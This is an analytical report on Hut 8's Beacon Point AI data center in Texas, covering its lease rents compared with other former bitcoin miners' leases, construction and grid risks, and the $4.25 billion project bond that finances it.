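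A large data center operator had told Genoot that the building costs little compared with the computers inside it. If so, many tenants could afford a higher rent and would care more about getting the space on time than about the price. Genoot has an interest in making his prices sound restrained, but the later leases give some support to his claim that he could have charged more.

If the escalator continues through the renewals, the tenant would pay about $194 per kilowatt in year 16 and $294 in year 30. With inflation at 2%, $294 would be worth about $166 in first-year money, a third more than the starting rent. Market rents would have to rise by about 3% a year from today's $125 to match the tenant's rent. The tenant might pay somewhat more than the market rent to avoid moving hundreds of megawatts of computers, but by year 30 it would be renting a building designed around the chips of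 2026.

### Hut 8's other leases

River Bend is the closest comparison because Hut 8 signed that lease five months earlier, with the same 15-year term and 3% escalator. Hut 8 (2025) valued it at $7.0 billion for 245 MW of IT capacity. That implies a first-year rent of about $128 per kilowatt a month, slightly more than at Phase 1.

The real difference may be smaller. Hut 8 expected River Bend's NOI to average $454 million a year, which implies a first-year rent of just under $125, almost identical to Phase 1's. That average comes to $6.8 billion over the 15-year base term, but Hut 8 put the base-term NOI at $6.9 billion. It also put the total with renewals at $17.7 billion, about $0.2 billion less than steady 3% growth would give. Both gaps would make sense if $100 million to $200 million of the base-term value came from something outside the regular schedule, such as rent on early halls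 before the 15 years begin. Costs that Hut 8 cannot pass on could explain part of the NOI gap, although Genoot said that River Bend's structure is the same as Beacon Point's.

Hut 8 may also earn money from River Bend outside the lease. In December 2025, it expected to sign a separate agreement with Fluidstack to run the data center, with Google backing those payments too. The $7.0 billion presumably excludes fees from such an agreement. Beacon Point could have a similar arrangement, since Genoot described the two deals as having the same structure, but the $9.8 billion probably excludes those fees too.

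Phase 2 has the same capacity, base-term value, escalator and expected NOI as Phase 1, so its rent per kilowatt is the same. But Hut 8 expects to deliver Phase 2's first hall in the second quarter of 2028, about nine months after Phase 1's. At a 6.129% discount rate, the same rent starting nine months later is worth about 4% less. Hut 8 did not get a higher rent to offset the delay, even though the tenant's right of first offer left the price open to negotiation. It did avoid having to find a new customer, and the tenant already knew the site.

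First-year rent under the December 2026 lease is about $128 a month per kilowatt of utility capacity (200 MW in total), 46% more than the $88 at Phase 1. If IT capacity is 140 to 150 MW, as the ratios at Hut 8's other campuses suggest, the rent is about $171 to $183 a month per kilowatt of IT capacity.

The most obvious reason is speed, since the site already has power and Hut 8 aims to finish construction in the second quarter of 2027, about six months after signing. The Phase 1 tenant had to wait more than a year for its first hall, and the Phase 2 tenant will wait nearly two. Genoot said in the December announcement that infrastructure is the constraint and that "speed to compute is increasingly a competitive differentiator," EconoTimes reported. Market rents may also have risen since May, and a smaller building can cost more per kilowatt.

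Hut 8 may also have had to give something up to offer this speed, if the new data center uses the power that American Bitcoin is vacating. The December lease brings in $97 million more in its first year than it would at Phase 1's rent per kilowatt of utility capacity. That extra rent would cover the $243 million due to American Bitcoin in about two and a half years, not counting the mining income that Hut 8 loses at the site.

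### Leases by other former miners

TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner that moved into AI data centers, has signed two large leases that are useful comparisons for Hut 8's rent. In August 2025, it leased more than 360 MW of IT capacity in western New York to Fluidstack. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) puts the revenue at $6.7 billion over the initial 10-year terms and about $16 billion with extensions. Google guarantees $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations.

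The second lease is with Anthropic, the AI developer. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic would pay $19 billion over 20 years for a data center in Hawesville, Kentucky, on the site of a former aluminum smelter. The campus has 480 MW of gross power and will supply about 401 MW of IT capacity, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. The lease has two five-year renewal options.

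Average rents are hard to compare across these leases because the leases have different lengths. If two leases start at the same rent and the rent rises 3% a year, a 20-year lease will have a higher average rent than a 10-year one. The table therefore also includes an estimate of the first year's rent. For the two TeraWulf leases, the estimate assumes that rent rises 3% a year, so the actual starting rent would be higher if it rises more slowly.

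| Lease | IT capacity | Base term and value | First-year rent per kW-month | Average rent per kW-month | Credit behind the rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon Point, Phase 1 and Phase 2 (each) | 352 MW | 15 years, $9.8 billion | $125 | $155 | Tenant rated AA− or better |
| River Bend | 245 MW | 15 years, $7.0 billion | $125–128 | $154–159 | Google backstop for the base term |
| Hut 8, December 2026 | About 140–150 MW (estimate) | 18 years, $7.2 billion | $171–183 | $222–238 | Rating unknown |
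| TeraWulf and Fluidstack | More than 360 MW | 10 years, $6.7 billion | Up to $135 | Up to $155 | Google guarantee of $3.2 billion |
| TeraWulf and Anthropic | 401 MW | 20 years, $19 billion | $147 | $197 | Investment-grade support expected |

The TeraWulf lease with Fluidstack shows why average rent alone is a poor guide. Its average rent is about the same as Phase 1's, but its term is 10 years instead of 15, so its rent probably starts about 8% higher. Its headline value of $6.7 billion is slightly less than River Bend's $7.0 billion, even though it covers nearly 50% more IT capacity.

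The Anthropic lease is worth nearly twice as much as Phase 1, but much of the difference comes from its longer term and greater capacity. With the assumed escalator, its first 15 years would be worth about $13.2 billion. Phase 1 would be worth $11.2 billion if it had the same 401 MW, so TeraWulf's rent is about 18% higher for the same capacity and term.

That comparison may still overstate the difference. TeraWulf's $19 billion is revenue, and TeraWulf may have to pay some running costs that the tenant pays at Beacon Point. If those costs took 15% of the rent, the remainder would be about the same as Hut 8's. TeraWulf also plans to deliver sooner, starting in the second half of 2027 and reaching full capacity in early 2028, before Phase 2's first hall is due.

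Cipher Digital, another former miner, shows how a longer lease can raise a headline figure. Griffith (2026), in *Cipher Digital Books First AI Lease Revenue*, reported that Cipher's Barber Lake lease had grown to 20 years and $9.1 billion, and NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) also reported the extension. The total is close to Phase 1's $9.8 billion but is spread over five more years. With a 3% escalator, the first 15 years would account for only about $6.3 billion, and the final five would add the other $2.8 billion without any increase in yearly rent beyond the escalator.

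### How much the tenant's credit explains

A landlord can borrow more cheaply when its tenant has strong credit, so it can accept a lower rent. The leases in the table broadly fit this pattern. Beacon Point and River Bend have the lowest starting rents, and both have very strong credit behind them. Google, which backs the River Bend lease, has ratings of AA+ from S&P and Aa2 from Moody's. TeraWulf's Fluidstack lease seems to start at a somewhat higher rent, and Google's guarantee covers less than half of that initial rent.

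The Anthropic lease is the most useful test because TeraWulf announced it only two weeks before Hut 8 announced Phase 2, so market changes can explain little of the gap. TeraWulf expected investment-grade credit support but did not disclose a rating, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Surges on $19B Anthropic AI Lease, $450M Fluidstack JV Exit*. The support could therefore be rated several notches below Hut 8's tenant.

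At a discount rate of 6.129%, 15 years of Hut 8's Phase 1 rent is worth about $17,300 per kilowatt of IT capacity. TeraWulf's estimated rent over the same period has the same value at a discount rate of about 8.5%. If both landlords had the same costs, an investor would prefer Hut 8's lower rent only if they wanted more than about 2.4 percentage points of extra return for the added risk of TeraWulf's lease.

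Bonds rated BBB usually yield at most about one percentage point more than those rated AA. If TeraWulf does obtain investment-grade support, credit therefore probably explains less than half of the difference in rent. Running costs, delivery dates and the sites themselves could account for the rest. Hut 8 may also have charged less than it could have, as Genoot suggested.

Hut 8's mining leases show a similar trade-off between return and security. Genoot said the company aims for annual returns of about 20% to 25% on the cost of building sites for American Bitcoin, under five-year triple-net leases. Beacon Point's return of 12% to 21% is probably lower, but its income is committed for three times as long and comes from a much stronger tenant, so Hut 8 could finance most of the construction with long-term debt.

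## Construction, power supply and delivery dates

Hut 8 expects first power at Beacon Point in the first quarter of 2027 and plans to hand over the first Phase 1 data hall in the third quarter. In July 2026 it said the power was on schedule and crews were preparing the site. It is less clear who pays if construction runs late or over budget, and whether a state review of data centers could delay the grid connection.

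### When the rent starts

The tenant is leasing powered, cooled space for its computers, so it would normally owe nothing for an unfinished hall. Hut 8 has not published the clause that sets when rent starts, but comments by Glennan, the finance chief, suggest that it starts hall by hall. In August he said that lease revenue would begin as Hut 8 delivers the halls at River Bend and Beacon Point, according to StatementDog's transcript of the earnings call, *Hut 8 Corp (HUT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). In May he had said that Hut 8's data center revenue would change starting in the second quarter of 2027, according to StatementDog's *Hut 8 Corp (HUT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Only the first hall at River Bend is due by then.

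Glennan was describing accounting revenue, which can begin before the tenant pays cash, for example if a lease includes rent-free months. The date of the first payment is therefore less certain than the hall-by-hall pattern.

If the six halls are equal in size, each has about 59 MW of IT capacity and earns about $7.3 million a month in its first year. Interest on the construction bond is about $22 million a month, so the rent from three halls would roughly cover it. Hut 8 could probably cope with one late hall, but a late grid connection would be much more serious because it could delay all six.

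Genoot said a second building at River Bend would start delivering halls once the first was finished. If Hut 8 follows the same order at Beacon Point, it would have to hand over six halls in the nine months or so before Phase 2's first hall is due, or one about every six weeks, with the last around the end of March 2028. On that schedule, Hut 8 would collect roughly $360 million in the first 12 months, compared with $527 million if all the halls opened together.

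### The Phase 1 building

Phase 1 will have six data halls and an on-site substation on a property of about 521 acres, according to Hut 8's June bond announcement. The substation will lower the voltage of grid power so the building can use it. Hut 8 is paying for the substation with proceeds from the bond, so the first-power date depends on Hut 8's construction work as well as on AEP Texas.

Nvidia's DSX reference architecture is a template for the layout, power and cooling of very large AI data centers. Adopting it raised Phase 1's planned IT capacity from 224 MW to 352 MW, or from about 37 MW to 59 MW per hall if the number of halls stayed the same. The utility supply stayed at 500 MW, so the power left for cooling, losses and spare capacity fell from 276 MW to 148 MW.

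The power left for cooling and other overhead is probably enough. It equals 42% of the computing load, and efficient liquid-cooled data centers often need less than 30%. But a closed-loop system has to remove heat without evaporating water, which takes more electricity during Nueces County's hot summers. If cooling needed more power than planned, less would be left for the computers, and the rent seems to depend on IT capacity.

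The redesign came late, and by May Hut 8 had already ordered all the equipment with long delivery times, according to Genoot. These orders help the schedule but leave little room for another redesign, since large transformers can take more than a year to arrive.

### The grid connection

Hut 8 said that by May it had signed an interconnection agreement with AEP Texas for 1,000 MW, with first power expected in early 2027. Such an agreement generally commits the utility to connect a site and deliver power to it up to an agreed limit, once the customer has paid for or guaranteed the necessary equipment. Hut 8's project page, *Beacon Point*, states that the company has funded all the infrastructure needed to serve the campus.

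The agreement with AEP Texas covers the delivery of electricity but not the electricity itself. Hut 8's July announcement describes it as covering "electric delivery service," and AEP Texas owns power lines but does not sell power to customers. Customers in this part of Texas buy their power from competing retailers, so either Hut 8 or the tenant needs a separate supply contract. The tenant seems to bear the cost of the power whichever company signs that contract. Hut 8 did not name a supplier in the July announcement.

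A grid connection does not guarantee uninterrupted power either. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires large new users to be able to cut their consumption in a grid emergency. Power use for AI computing can also rise or fall very quickly, which disturbs the voltage on nearby lines. Hut 8 has included batteries in the design to limit this, according to Guajardo in *Company planning data center in Nueces County supports Abbott’s audit*.

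First power is also much easier to reach than full power. One hall needs about 83 MW of utility capacity, so Hut 8 could meet its early-2027 date with less than a tenth of the 1,000 MW. Phase 1 needs 500 MW by the time its last hall opens, and the July announcement includes no date by which AEP Texas will be able to deliver that much.

### State review and local objections

On 3 August 2026, Governor Abbott told the Public Utility Commission, which regulates electricity in Texas, and ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, to verify every data center that plans to connect. Guajardo reported that ERCOT was considering requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and that data centers made up about 90% of them. Beacon Point had no grid power yet, so the order appears to cover it.

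The next day, Cantor Fitzgerald analyst Brett Knoblauch asked Genoot how far Beacon Point was "grandfathered," or exempt because of its earlier approvals. Genoot said that Hut 8 had already given the state information on the site's water and power use, and that he was confident in what the company had submitted during the "batch process." He did not say that Beacon Point was exempt.

In a batch process, ERCOT studies many large requests together to see how much power the grid can carry. If Beacon Point is in one, its full 1,000 MW may depend on the study's result as well as on the agreement with AEP Texas. Genoot's answer does not settle this, and it is probably the largest open question about the power supply.

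State pressure contributed to the end of one project in July, when the developer Diode dropped a proposed data center in Henderson County after concluding that it did not meet the governor's directives, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott’s Standards* (2026). Hut 8 is in a stronger position because it has a signed connection agreement, two leases and the money for Phase 1, so delay or extra conditions seem more likely than cancellation.

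Local objections could also add to the cost. *Calallen residents worry proposed Hut 8 AI data center will bring noise* (Molina, 2026) reports that the site is just feet from some homes in Calallen, a part of Corpus Christi. Cooling systems that do not evaporate water usually rely on large banks of fans, so the water-saving design may make noise harder to control. Hut 8 says outside firms are studying the noise and that it will take measures if necessary. With the main equipment already on order, those measures might include sound barriers or changes to the fans.

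Water seems less likely to cause a delay. Hut 8 plans to fill the cooling loop once, with water from outside the county, and use that water for about four to seven years. It expects restrooms, sinks and similar uses to take about 10,000 gallons a day per phase, roughly as much as a restaurant. The Coastal Watch Association, a local conservation group, has also objected to the wastewater, but a site that uses so little water each day should not produce much.

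Abbott also asks about public financial assistance in his order. If Beacon Point lost any property tax relief after the tenant started paying rent, the tenant would pay the extra tax under the triple-net lease.

### What Jacobs and Vertiv do

River Bend is an example of how Hut 8 divides the work. Hut 8 contracted Jacobs to handle every stage there from design to final testing, and Jacobs hired Vertiv to supply the complete equipment package, according to King & Spalding (2026). If Vertiv is late, Jacobs is responsible to Hut 8 for the delay.

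The arrangement at Beacon Point may be slightly different. King & Spalding describes Jacobs as "working alongside" Vertiv, which could loosely describe the same structure or mean that Vertiv has its own contract with Hut 8. If the contracts are separate, Jacobs and Vertiv could blame each other for a delay, and Hut 8 might have to bear the cost during the dispute.

Hut 8 may also be buying some equipment itself. Genoot said his staff worked out what transformers and switchboards cost to make, then used those estimates to negotiate with suppliers. A contractor is usually not responsible if equipment that its client bought arrives late.

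King & Spalding discloses no price cap, contingency or delay damages for the Phase 1 contract. A price cap would make Jacobs pay for overruns above a set amount, and a contingency would reserve money in the budget for unexpected costs. Genoot said that if construction at River Bend costs less than expected, the surplus can go back to Hut 8. A developer that keeps the savings often bears at least some of the overruns too, so this is weak evidence that Hut 8 would bear some under the Phase 1 contract.

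If Phase 1 cost 10% more than an assumed $4.25 billion, the extra $425 million would equal nearly ten months of first-year rent. Hut 8's project page lists about $8.5 billion for each phase, but that figure includes the computers, so it is of little use for estimating the building's cost.

Hut 8 has limited experience with projects like this. Mark Eidelman, its head of investor relations, said to Genoot in August that the company "has not yet delivered projects of the scale on this timeline." Genoot replied that Hut 8 had repeatedly connected industrial-scale sites to power. In May he had said that it had built about one gigawatt of energy infrastructure without a general contractor. That experience is useful for the substation and grid connection, but less so for liquid cooling and backup systems, which traditional bitcoin mines mostly don't have.

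### Progress against the schedule

| Milestone | Target | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First power | First quarter of 2027 | Given in May 2026, reaffirmed in July |
| First Phase 1 hall | Third quarter of 2027 | Given in May 2026 |
| Last Phase 1 hall | About the end of March 2028 | Estimate from the spacing above |
| First Phase 2 hall | Second quarter of 2028 | Given in July 2026 |

The Energy Mag reported both May dates. In July, Hut 8 said that first power was still on schedule, site preparation was under way and it had bought the critical equipment with long delivery times. It did not repeat the date for the first Phase 1 hall, but gave no sign that the date had changed.

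Local reporting supports the claim that work had begun. Guajardo reported that Hector Gonzales of the Coastal Watch Association flew over the site in July and later said the developers were clearing the land. The first hall was then 12 to 14 months away.

River Bend was further along. In his prepared remarks on the August call, Genoot gave several construction milestones for River Bend but none for Beacon Point. Workers at River Bend had begun putting up the building's steel frame in early June and the substation's in mid-July, and he expected them to finish the foundations by the end of August.

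River Bend's first hall is due one quarter before Beacon Point's. At the same pace, Beacon Point's steel frame should have started to go up in early September 2026, and its substation's steel by mid-October. The substation may need to be further ahead, because first power is due by the end of March. The latest of these progress reports is from August, too early to show whether Beacon Point has kept to this pace.

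Genoot calls Hut 8's schedules conservative, but Phase 1's is slightly shorter than River Bend's. River Bend's first hall is due 15 to 18 months after the lease announcement and Phase 1's after 14 to 17 months, even though Phase 1 has 44% more IT capacity. Hut 8 may have saved some time by repeating methods from River Bend, and it had begun developing Beacon Point before it had an AI tenant.

Hut 8 also has other projects due in 2027. River Bend's first hall is due in the second quarter, just before the first hall at Beacon Point, and its other halls should follow later in the year. Hut 8 also aims to finish a separate data center in the second quarter, under the 18-year lease it announced on 1 December 2026. Phase 2 of Beacon Point will be under construction at the same time. Hut 8 expects about 945 construction jobs for each phase, so the site could need up to 1,900 workers at once if the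 busiest periods overlap. The Gulf coast hurricane season also peaks in the third quarter, and even a storm that misses the site can stop work for several days.

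## What the $4.25 billion construction bond shows

About five weeks after announcing the Phase 1 lease, Hut 8 used it to borrow $4.25 billion for the building. The sale is useful evidence about the lease because the buyers probably know more about it than the public does. Investors in a private bond sale normally receive a confidential document describing the main contracts in detail. They lent against a building that did not yet exist, at an interest rate only 1.65 percentage points above that of US Treasury bonds. They would probably have demanded a much higher rate if the tenant could leave easily or if Hut 8 had overstated the rent.

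### How the rent repays the bond

The borrower is Beacon Point DC LLC, a project company that Hut 8 owns through other subsidiaries. According to Hut 8's August quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), bondholders have first claim on nearly all of the project company's assets and on ownership of the company. Those assets should include the right to collect rent under the lease, which would make the tenant's rent obligation part of the security for the debt.

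In a project bond of this kind, the money usually moves in this order:

1. The tenant pays rent to Beacon Point DC, into accounts that the bondholders have a claim on.
2. Beacon Point DC pays its own running costs, which are very small under the triple-net lease.
3. It pays interest and principal to the bondholders every 30 May and 30 November.
4. It refills its debt service reserve, a fund for making payments when rent falls short.
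5. It pays what is left to Hut 8, if the bond's rules allow.

Hut 8 has confirmed the accounts, the reserve and the payment dates, but not the exact order.

The debt is non-recourse, so bondholders can take the project if Beacon Point DC defaults but cannot demand repayment from Hut 8. The tenant does not guarantee the bond either. It owes rent to its landlord but has no direct obligation to the bondholders.

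Hut 8's existing business could not have supported this much debt. Analysts expect the whole company to earn $299 million in revenue in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), while interest on the Beacon Point and River Bend bonds comes to about $462 million a year. Until the halls open, Hut 8 has to cover that interest mainly with money it has already raised.

### The terms compared with River Bend

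Hut 8 had sold a similar bond for River Bend less than six weeks earlier.

| | Beacon Point, Phase 1 | River Bend |
|---|---|---|
| Closing date | 9 June 2026 | 30 April 2026 |
| Amount | $4.25 billion | $3.25 billion |
| Interest rate | 6.129% | 6.192% |
| Margin over Treasuries | 1.65 percentage points | 1.85 percentage points |
| Rating | Baa2 (Moody's) | BBB− (S&P and Fitch) |
| Principal repayments begin | 30 May 2030 | 15 May 2028 |
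| Final repayment | 30 November 2042 | 15 November 2042 |
| Share of project cost borrowed | Not disclosed | About 95% |
| Debt per MW of IT capacity | $12.1 million | $13.3 million |

The interest rates understate the improvement because Treasury yields rose by about 0.14 percentage points between the two sales, offsetting most of the reduction in the margin. At River Bend's margin, Hut 8 would have paid about $8.5 million more a year on the Beacon Point bond.

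Hut 8 (2026) called the bond the largest, tightest-priced and highest-rated investment-grade bond to finance construction of a data center with a single owner. River Bend's bond was the first of that type, so the claim is less impressive than it sounds. Investors ordered substantially more of the Beacon Point bond than was available, but Hut 8 did not say how much more.

Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised Hut 8 on both bond sales, describes the bonds as investment-grade but also counts them among the largest "high yield" offerings in digital infrastructure. "High yield" normally means junk debt, but these bonds are rated investment-grade.

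### What the money pays for

The proceeds pay for the Phase 1 data center and its substation, fill the debt service reserve, and cover fees. Issuing the bond cost $46.4 million. Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Hut 8* that about $184 million of the proceeds at River Bend repaid Hut 8 for what it had already put into that project. Hut 8 has listed no such repayment at Beacon Point.

Milbank (2026) called River Bend's 95% the highest share of project cost ever borrowed through a bond of this kind. The share at Beacon Point may be just as high. Hut 8 says the River Bend money finances "a portion of" construction, but doesn't use that phrase for Beacon Point, which it calls "fully funded at the project level."

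If the bond does cover the whole building, its size helps show whether Genoot's estimate of $9 million to $11 million per megawatt refers to utility capacity or IT capacity. If he meant utility capacity, the building would cost more than the bond raised. If he meant IT capacity, about $0.4 billion to $1.1 billion would be left for reserves, fees and interest during construction. This bond fits IT capacity better, although River Bend's cost fits utility capacity. Hut 8 may also have paid some of Beacon Point's costs itself before June, in which case "fully funded" could include that money.

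### How well the rent covers the debt

Lenders measure their safety margin with the debt service coverage ratio, which is the income available in a year divided by the interest and principal due that year. At a ratio of 1.0, the income just covers the payments. Hut 8 gave no ratio for Beacon Point in its June announcement or its quarterly report, but the rent schedule allows an estimate.

The simplest assumption is that Beacon Point DC pays only interest, about $260 million a year, until the end of 2029 and then repays the debt in equal instalments, which would bring payments to about $479 million a year from 2030. The table treats 2028 as the first year of full rent because the halls should open between the third quarter of 2027 and about March 2028.

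| Year | Rent | Debt payments | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $527 million | $260 million | 2.0 |
| 2030 | $559 million | $479 million | 1.17 |
| 2035 | $648 million | $479 million | 1.35 |
| 2042 | $797 million | $479 million | 1.66 |

The actual payments probably start lower than this and end higher. Equal instalments would include about $222 million of principal in 2030, but Hut 8's quarterly report shows only $238 million due that year on both bonds together. That would leave just $16 million for the River Bend bond, which is unlikely because $101 million is due on it in 2029.

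River Bend's scheduled principal and interest payments total about $286 million in 2028 and $295 million in 2029, an increase of 3%. The rent there also rises by 3% a year, so Hut 8 seems to have set the payments to rise with the rent. If River Bend's payments grow by another 3% in 2030, about $116 million of that year's principal is for River Bend and $122 million is for Beacon Point.

On that estimate, Beacon Point DC would owe about $381 million in 2030, including interest, and coverage would be about 1.47. Later payments would have to be larger to repay the debt by 2042. If they rose with the rent, they would increase from about $424 million in 2031 to $587 million in 2042, and coverage would stay near 1.36.

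With a coverage ratio of 1.36, the project company could still pay its debts from rent if Hut 8 delivered only five of the six halls. Rent would fall by a sixth, and coverage would drop to about 1.13. With only four halls, coverage would be about 0.91, and rent would no longer be enough to pay the debts.

The late start to principal repayments also gives Hut 8 some protection against delay. If every hall opened two years late, rent would still begin shortly before the first principal payment in May 2030. But interest would still be due during the delay, and the reserve might not cover it for long. Hut 8 has not published the size of the reserve, but six months of interest, a common amount, would be about $130 million.

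### Why the bond's rating is lower than the tenant's

The bond's rating is at least five notches below the tenant's. Hut 8 announced the rating without Moody's reasons, but the structure explains much of the gap.

The tenant's credit rating does not protect bondholders from construction risk, because the tenant probably owes no rent on an unfinished hall. The first three interest payments, totaling about $384 million, are due by the end of November 2027, when most of the halls should still be unfinished. Even after completion, the tenant may be able to end the lease if Hut 8 seriously breaches it. Bondholders also depend on one building and one tenant, whereas a company rated AA− usually has many sources of income.

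The River Bend bond shows how much these project risks can lower a rating. S&P rated it eight notches below Google, which backs the rent. Beacon Point's better rating could reflect higher coverage, the direct lease with a strong tenant, or a difference between rating agencies, since Hut 8 has disclosed no Moody's rating for River Bend and no S&P or Fitch rating for Beacon Point.

KBRA, a smaller rating agency, gave a BBB rating, the equivalent of Baa2, to $14 billion of similar debt for a Michigan data center project. It cited the tenant's limited termination rights, the full pass-through of operating costs, and a repayment schedule that does not rely on lease renewals. Hut 8 has described similar protections at Beacon Point.

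At the Michigan project, a parent company guarantees that the building will be completed, and rent starts on a fixed date. Neither protection has a known equivalent at Beacon Point. KBRA rated the Michigan project BBB with average coverage of only 1.14. If Beacon Point's coverage is near 1.4, the extra margin may make up for weaker protection during construction.

### Rules that protect bondholders

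Hut 8 describes the bond's covenants, the rules a borrower must follow, only as "customary." It gave more detail about the covenants on the River Bend bond in a filing on 1 May. Beacon Point's may be similar, since J.P. Morgan led both sales and Milbank advised on both. But Glennan said Hut 8 had worked out each term of the second bond from scratch, so some may differ.

At River Bend, the rules limit the project company's ability to borrow more, pay dividends, sell assets, take on unrelated business or change the lease. If Beacon Point has the same limit on lease changes, Hut 8 can't freely agree to lower the tenant's rent or let the tenant leave early in return for a payment. Extending the base term would be easier because it would give bondholders more committed rent.

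If certain defaults end the River Bend lease, the project company must offer to buy back the bond at face value. It would have just lost its main source of income, so it could probably buy the bond back only by finding a new tenant, selling the building or getting money from Hut 8. The rule mainly puts bondholders in a strong position to take over the project.

The filing also shows that River Bend has a guaranteed maximum price, a cap that normally holds unless the owner changes the design. This is the best public evidence that Hut 8 has some protection from cost overruns, but Jacobs may not have accepted the same terms for Phase 1. Certain reductions in the guaranteed price also require the project company to offer to buy back bonds, so bondholders may get some of the savings before Hut 8 does.

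Another River Bend term allows, but does not require, the project company to repay part of the debt early at face value if coverage falls below 1.1. This would be useful if, for example, Hut 8 delivered less capacity than planned and had construction money left to reduce the debt.

### The end of the lease and the end of the bond

The bond matures on 30 November 2042, about 15 years after the halls should open. If the base term runs separately for each hall, the terms will end between the third quarter of 2042 and about March 2043. Committed rent from some halls would end shortly before the last bond payment, but rent from the rest should still cover that payment.

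The rent would match the bond payments less well if the whole base term started with the first hall. The lease could then expire in mid-August 2042, leaving only about $166 million in rent after the May payment. The final bond payment would be $240 million with equal instalments, or about $294 million if payments rise with the rent. Beacon Point DC would need its reserve, earlier savings or a renewal to cover the shortfall.

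Lenders generally avoid relying on a renewal, as KBRA's reasoning shows, so the maturity date is modest evidence that the 15 years run from each hall's handover or from a later date, rather than from the first hall's handover. River Bend's bond supports the same reading. Chowdhry reported that its 16.5-year term matches the construction period plus the 15-year lease. This implies that the lease starts around November 2027, even though Hut 8 expects to deliver the first hall there by the end of June.

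### Does the bond remove refinancing risk?

Hut 8 says the fully amortizing structure eliminates refinancing risk at the project level. This is correct if Hut 8 completes the building and the tenant pays, because scheduled payments reduce the debt to zero by November 2042 at a fixed interest rate. Developers often use a construction loan that lasts only a few years and then replace it with long-term debt, which can be expensive if interest rates have risen or lenders have become less willing to finance data centers.

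In exchange, Hut 8 has largely given up the chance to refinance at a lower rate. Before 30 May 2042, Beacon Point DC can repay early only at a "make-whole" price, which compensates bondholders for the interest they would lose. Construction is one of the main risks, so the project might be able to borrow more cheaply once the halls are open. A rate one percentage point lower would save about $42.5 million a year on the full $4.25 billion, but the make-whole payment would probably offset most of the saving.

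Hut 8 could still need new money if construction went over budget, because the project company might have to raise more before it had any rent. A takeover of Hut 8 could also create a need for money, because some changes of control require the project company to offer to buy back the bond. At River Bend, the price for such a buyback is 101% of face value.

### Does it avoid dilution?

Hut 8 calls the bond non-dilutive and expects to issue no shares to fund the project. Issuing shares would dilute existing shareholders by reducing the fraction of the company that each share represents. Hut 8's share count rose 11.9% in the first half of 2026, from 110.1 million to 123.2 million, but little of that increase seems to have funded Beacon Point.

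| Source of new shares, first half of 2026 | Shares |
|---|---|
| Conversion of a 2024 loan from the investment firm Coatue | 9.7 million |
| Sales on the stock market | 2.1 million |
| Employee options and stock awards | 1.3 million |

The Coatue loan predates both AI leases. Coatue converted it into shares in May at $16.395 each, a price set in 2024. Hut 8 sold shares on the market only in the first quarter, raising about $120 million at an average of about $57 a share. Both bonds closed in the second quarter, so the claim is reasonable for the bond itself.

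The claim doesn't apply to everything Hut 8 is building, because a developer has to pay for land, engineering and deposits before it can sell a bond, and that money comes from the parent company. On the May earnings call, Hut 8 described its funding of growth more cautiously, as "minimally dilutive."

Hut 8 also correctly says that it has no recourse debt at the parent level. The Coatue loan was an unsecured obligation of the parent until it converted in May. The lender on Hut 8's remaining $200 million bitcoin-backed loan can claim only the pledged bitcoin. But both bonds appear on Hut 8's consolidated balance sheet, so it reported about $7.6 billion of borrowings and $1.8 billion of equity at the end of June.

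### What shareholders keep and what they could lose

Most of the base-term rent will go to bondholders. If payments follow the estimated schedule that rises with the rent, interest and principal will take about $6.9 billion of the $9.8 billion in rent. The remaining $2.9 billion or so, less than $200 million a year on average, would have to cover the project's share of overheads and tax before any was left as profit for shareholders.

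About $550 million of that surplus would arise in 2028 and 2029, before principal repayments begin. Hut 8 could use this money for other projects if the bond's terms permit withdrawals. Otherwise, the money would stay in the project, and bondholders would have a much larger cash reserve when repayments start.

The first five-year renewal could be worth more to shareholders than the whole base term. Rent would total about $4.4 billion if it kept rising by 3% a year, and Hut 8 would have repaid the bond by then. Shareholders would have to wait until the 2040s for this money, and the tenant may not renew.

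If the project failed, bondholders could take the building, the lease and any renewals. Hut 8 would lose whatever it had invested and all the future surplus, but would not owe the unpaid part of the $4.25 billion. Bondholders should not be able to claim Hut 8's other assets, including River Bend.

Non-recourse debt limits what Hut 8 has to pay, but the company might choose to put in more money to save the project. It wants an investment-grade rating for the whole company and hopes to finance more buildings this way, and a default would make both much harder.

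Hut 8 has less money available to cover construction cost overruns than its reported liquidity suggests. In its August results, Hut 8 (2026) reported about $8.1 billion of cash and bitcoin, but $6.8 billion of that was restricted cash, nearly all of it apparently from the two bonds. The group had $234 million of unrestricted cash, and some of its bitcoin belonged to American Bitcoin or served as collateral. If Hut 8 had to pay for a 10% overrun at Phase 1, the cost could exceed its unrestricted cash, and the company might have to sell bitcoin, borrow or issue shares.

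### Money for Phase 2

The $4.25 billion bond is for Phase 1 only, and Hut 8 does not seem to have sold one for Phase 2 as of early December 2026. This is not necessarily a bad sign, because Hut 8 took more than four months to sell the River Bend bond after announcing that lease, and about the same time has passed since it announced the Phase 2 lease in July.

In November, Hut 8 (2026) said it had expanded its "committed, non-dilutive funding capacity." Committed funding usually means lenders have agreed to provide money when the borrower asks for it. Hut 8 could use this funding to start Phase 2 and then replace it with a long-term bond, but the phrase alone does not show that it has set aside any of the money for that building.

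Phase 2 should be able to support a similar bond, since it has the same tenant, capacity and rent. That would raise Hut 8's project debt to about $11.75 billion. But Hut 8 agreed to the rent in July, so it bears the risk of higher interest rates until it borrows. One extra percentage point of interest on another $4.25 billion would cost about 8% of the first year's rent.

Lenders may also examine the power supply more closely than they did in June. They bought the Phase 1 bond before Governor Abbott's August order and before an unexpected delay in ERCOT's batch process. Webull reported that Brendler, the Rosenblatt analyst, considered the ERCOT risk "relatively small" because Hut 8 had already raised the Phase 1 money. The bond spares Hut 8 from raising that money during a delay, but it does not bring power to the site sooner. Phase 2 will not have the same protection until Hut 8 finances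 it.

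## Who the tenant is

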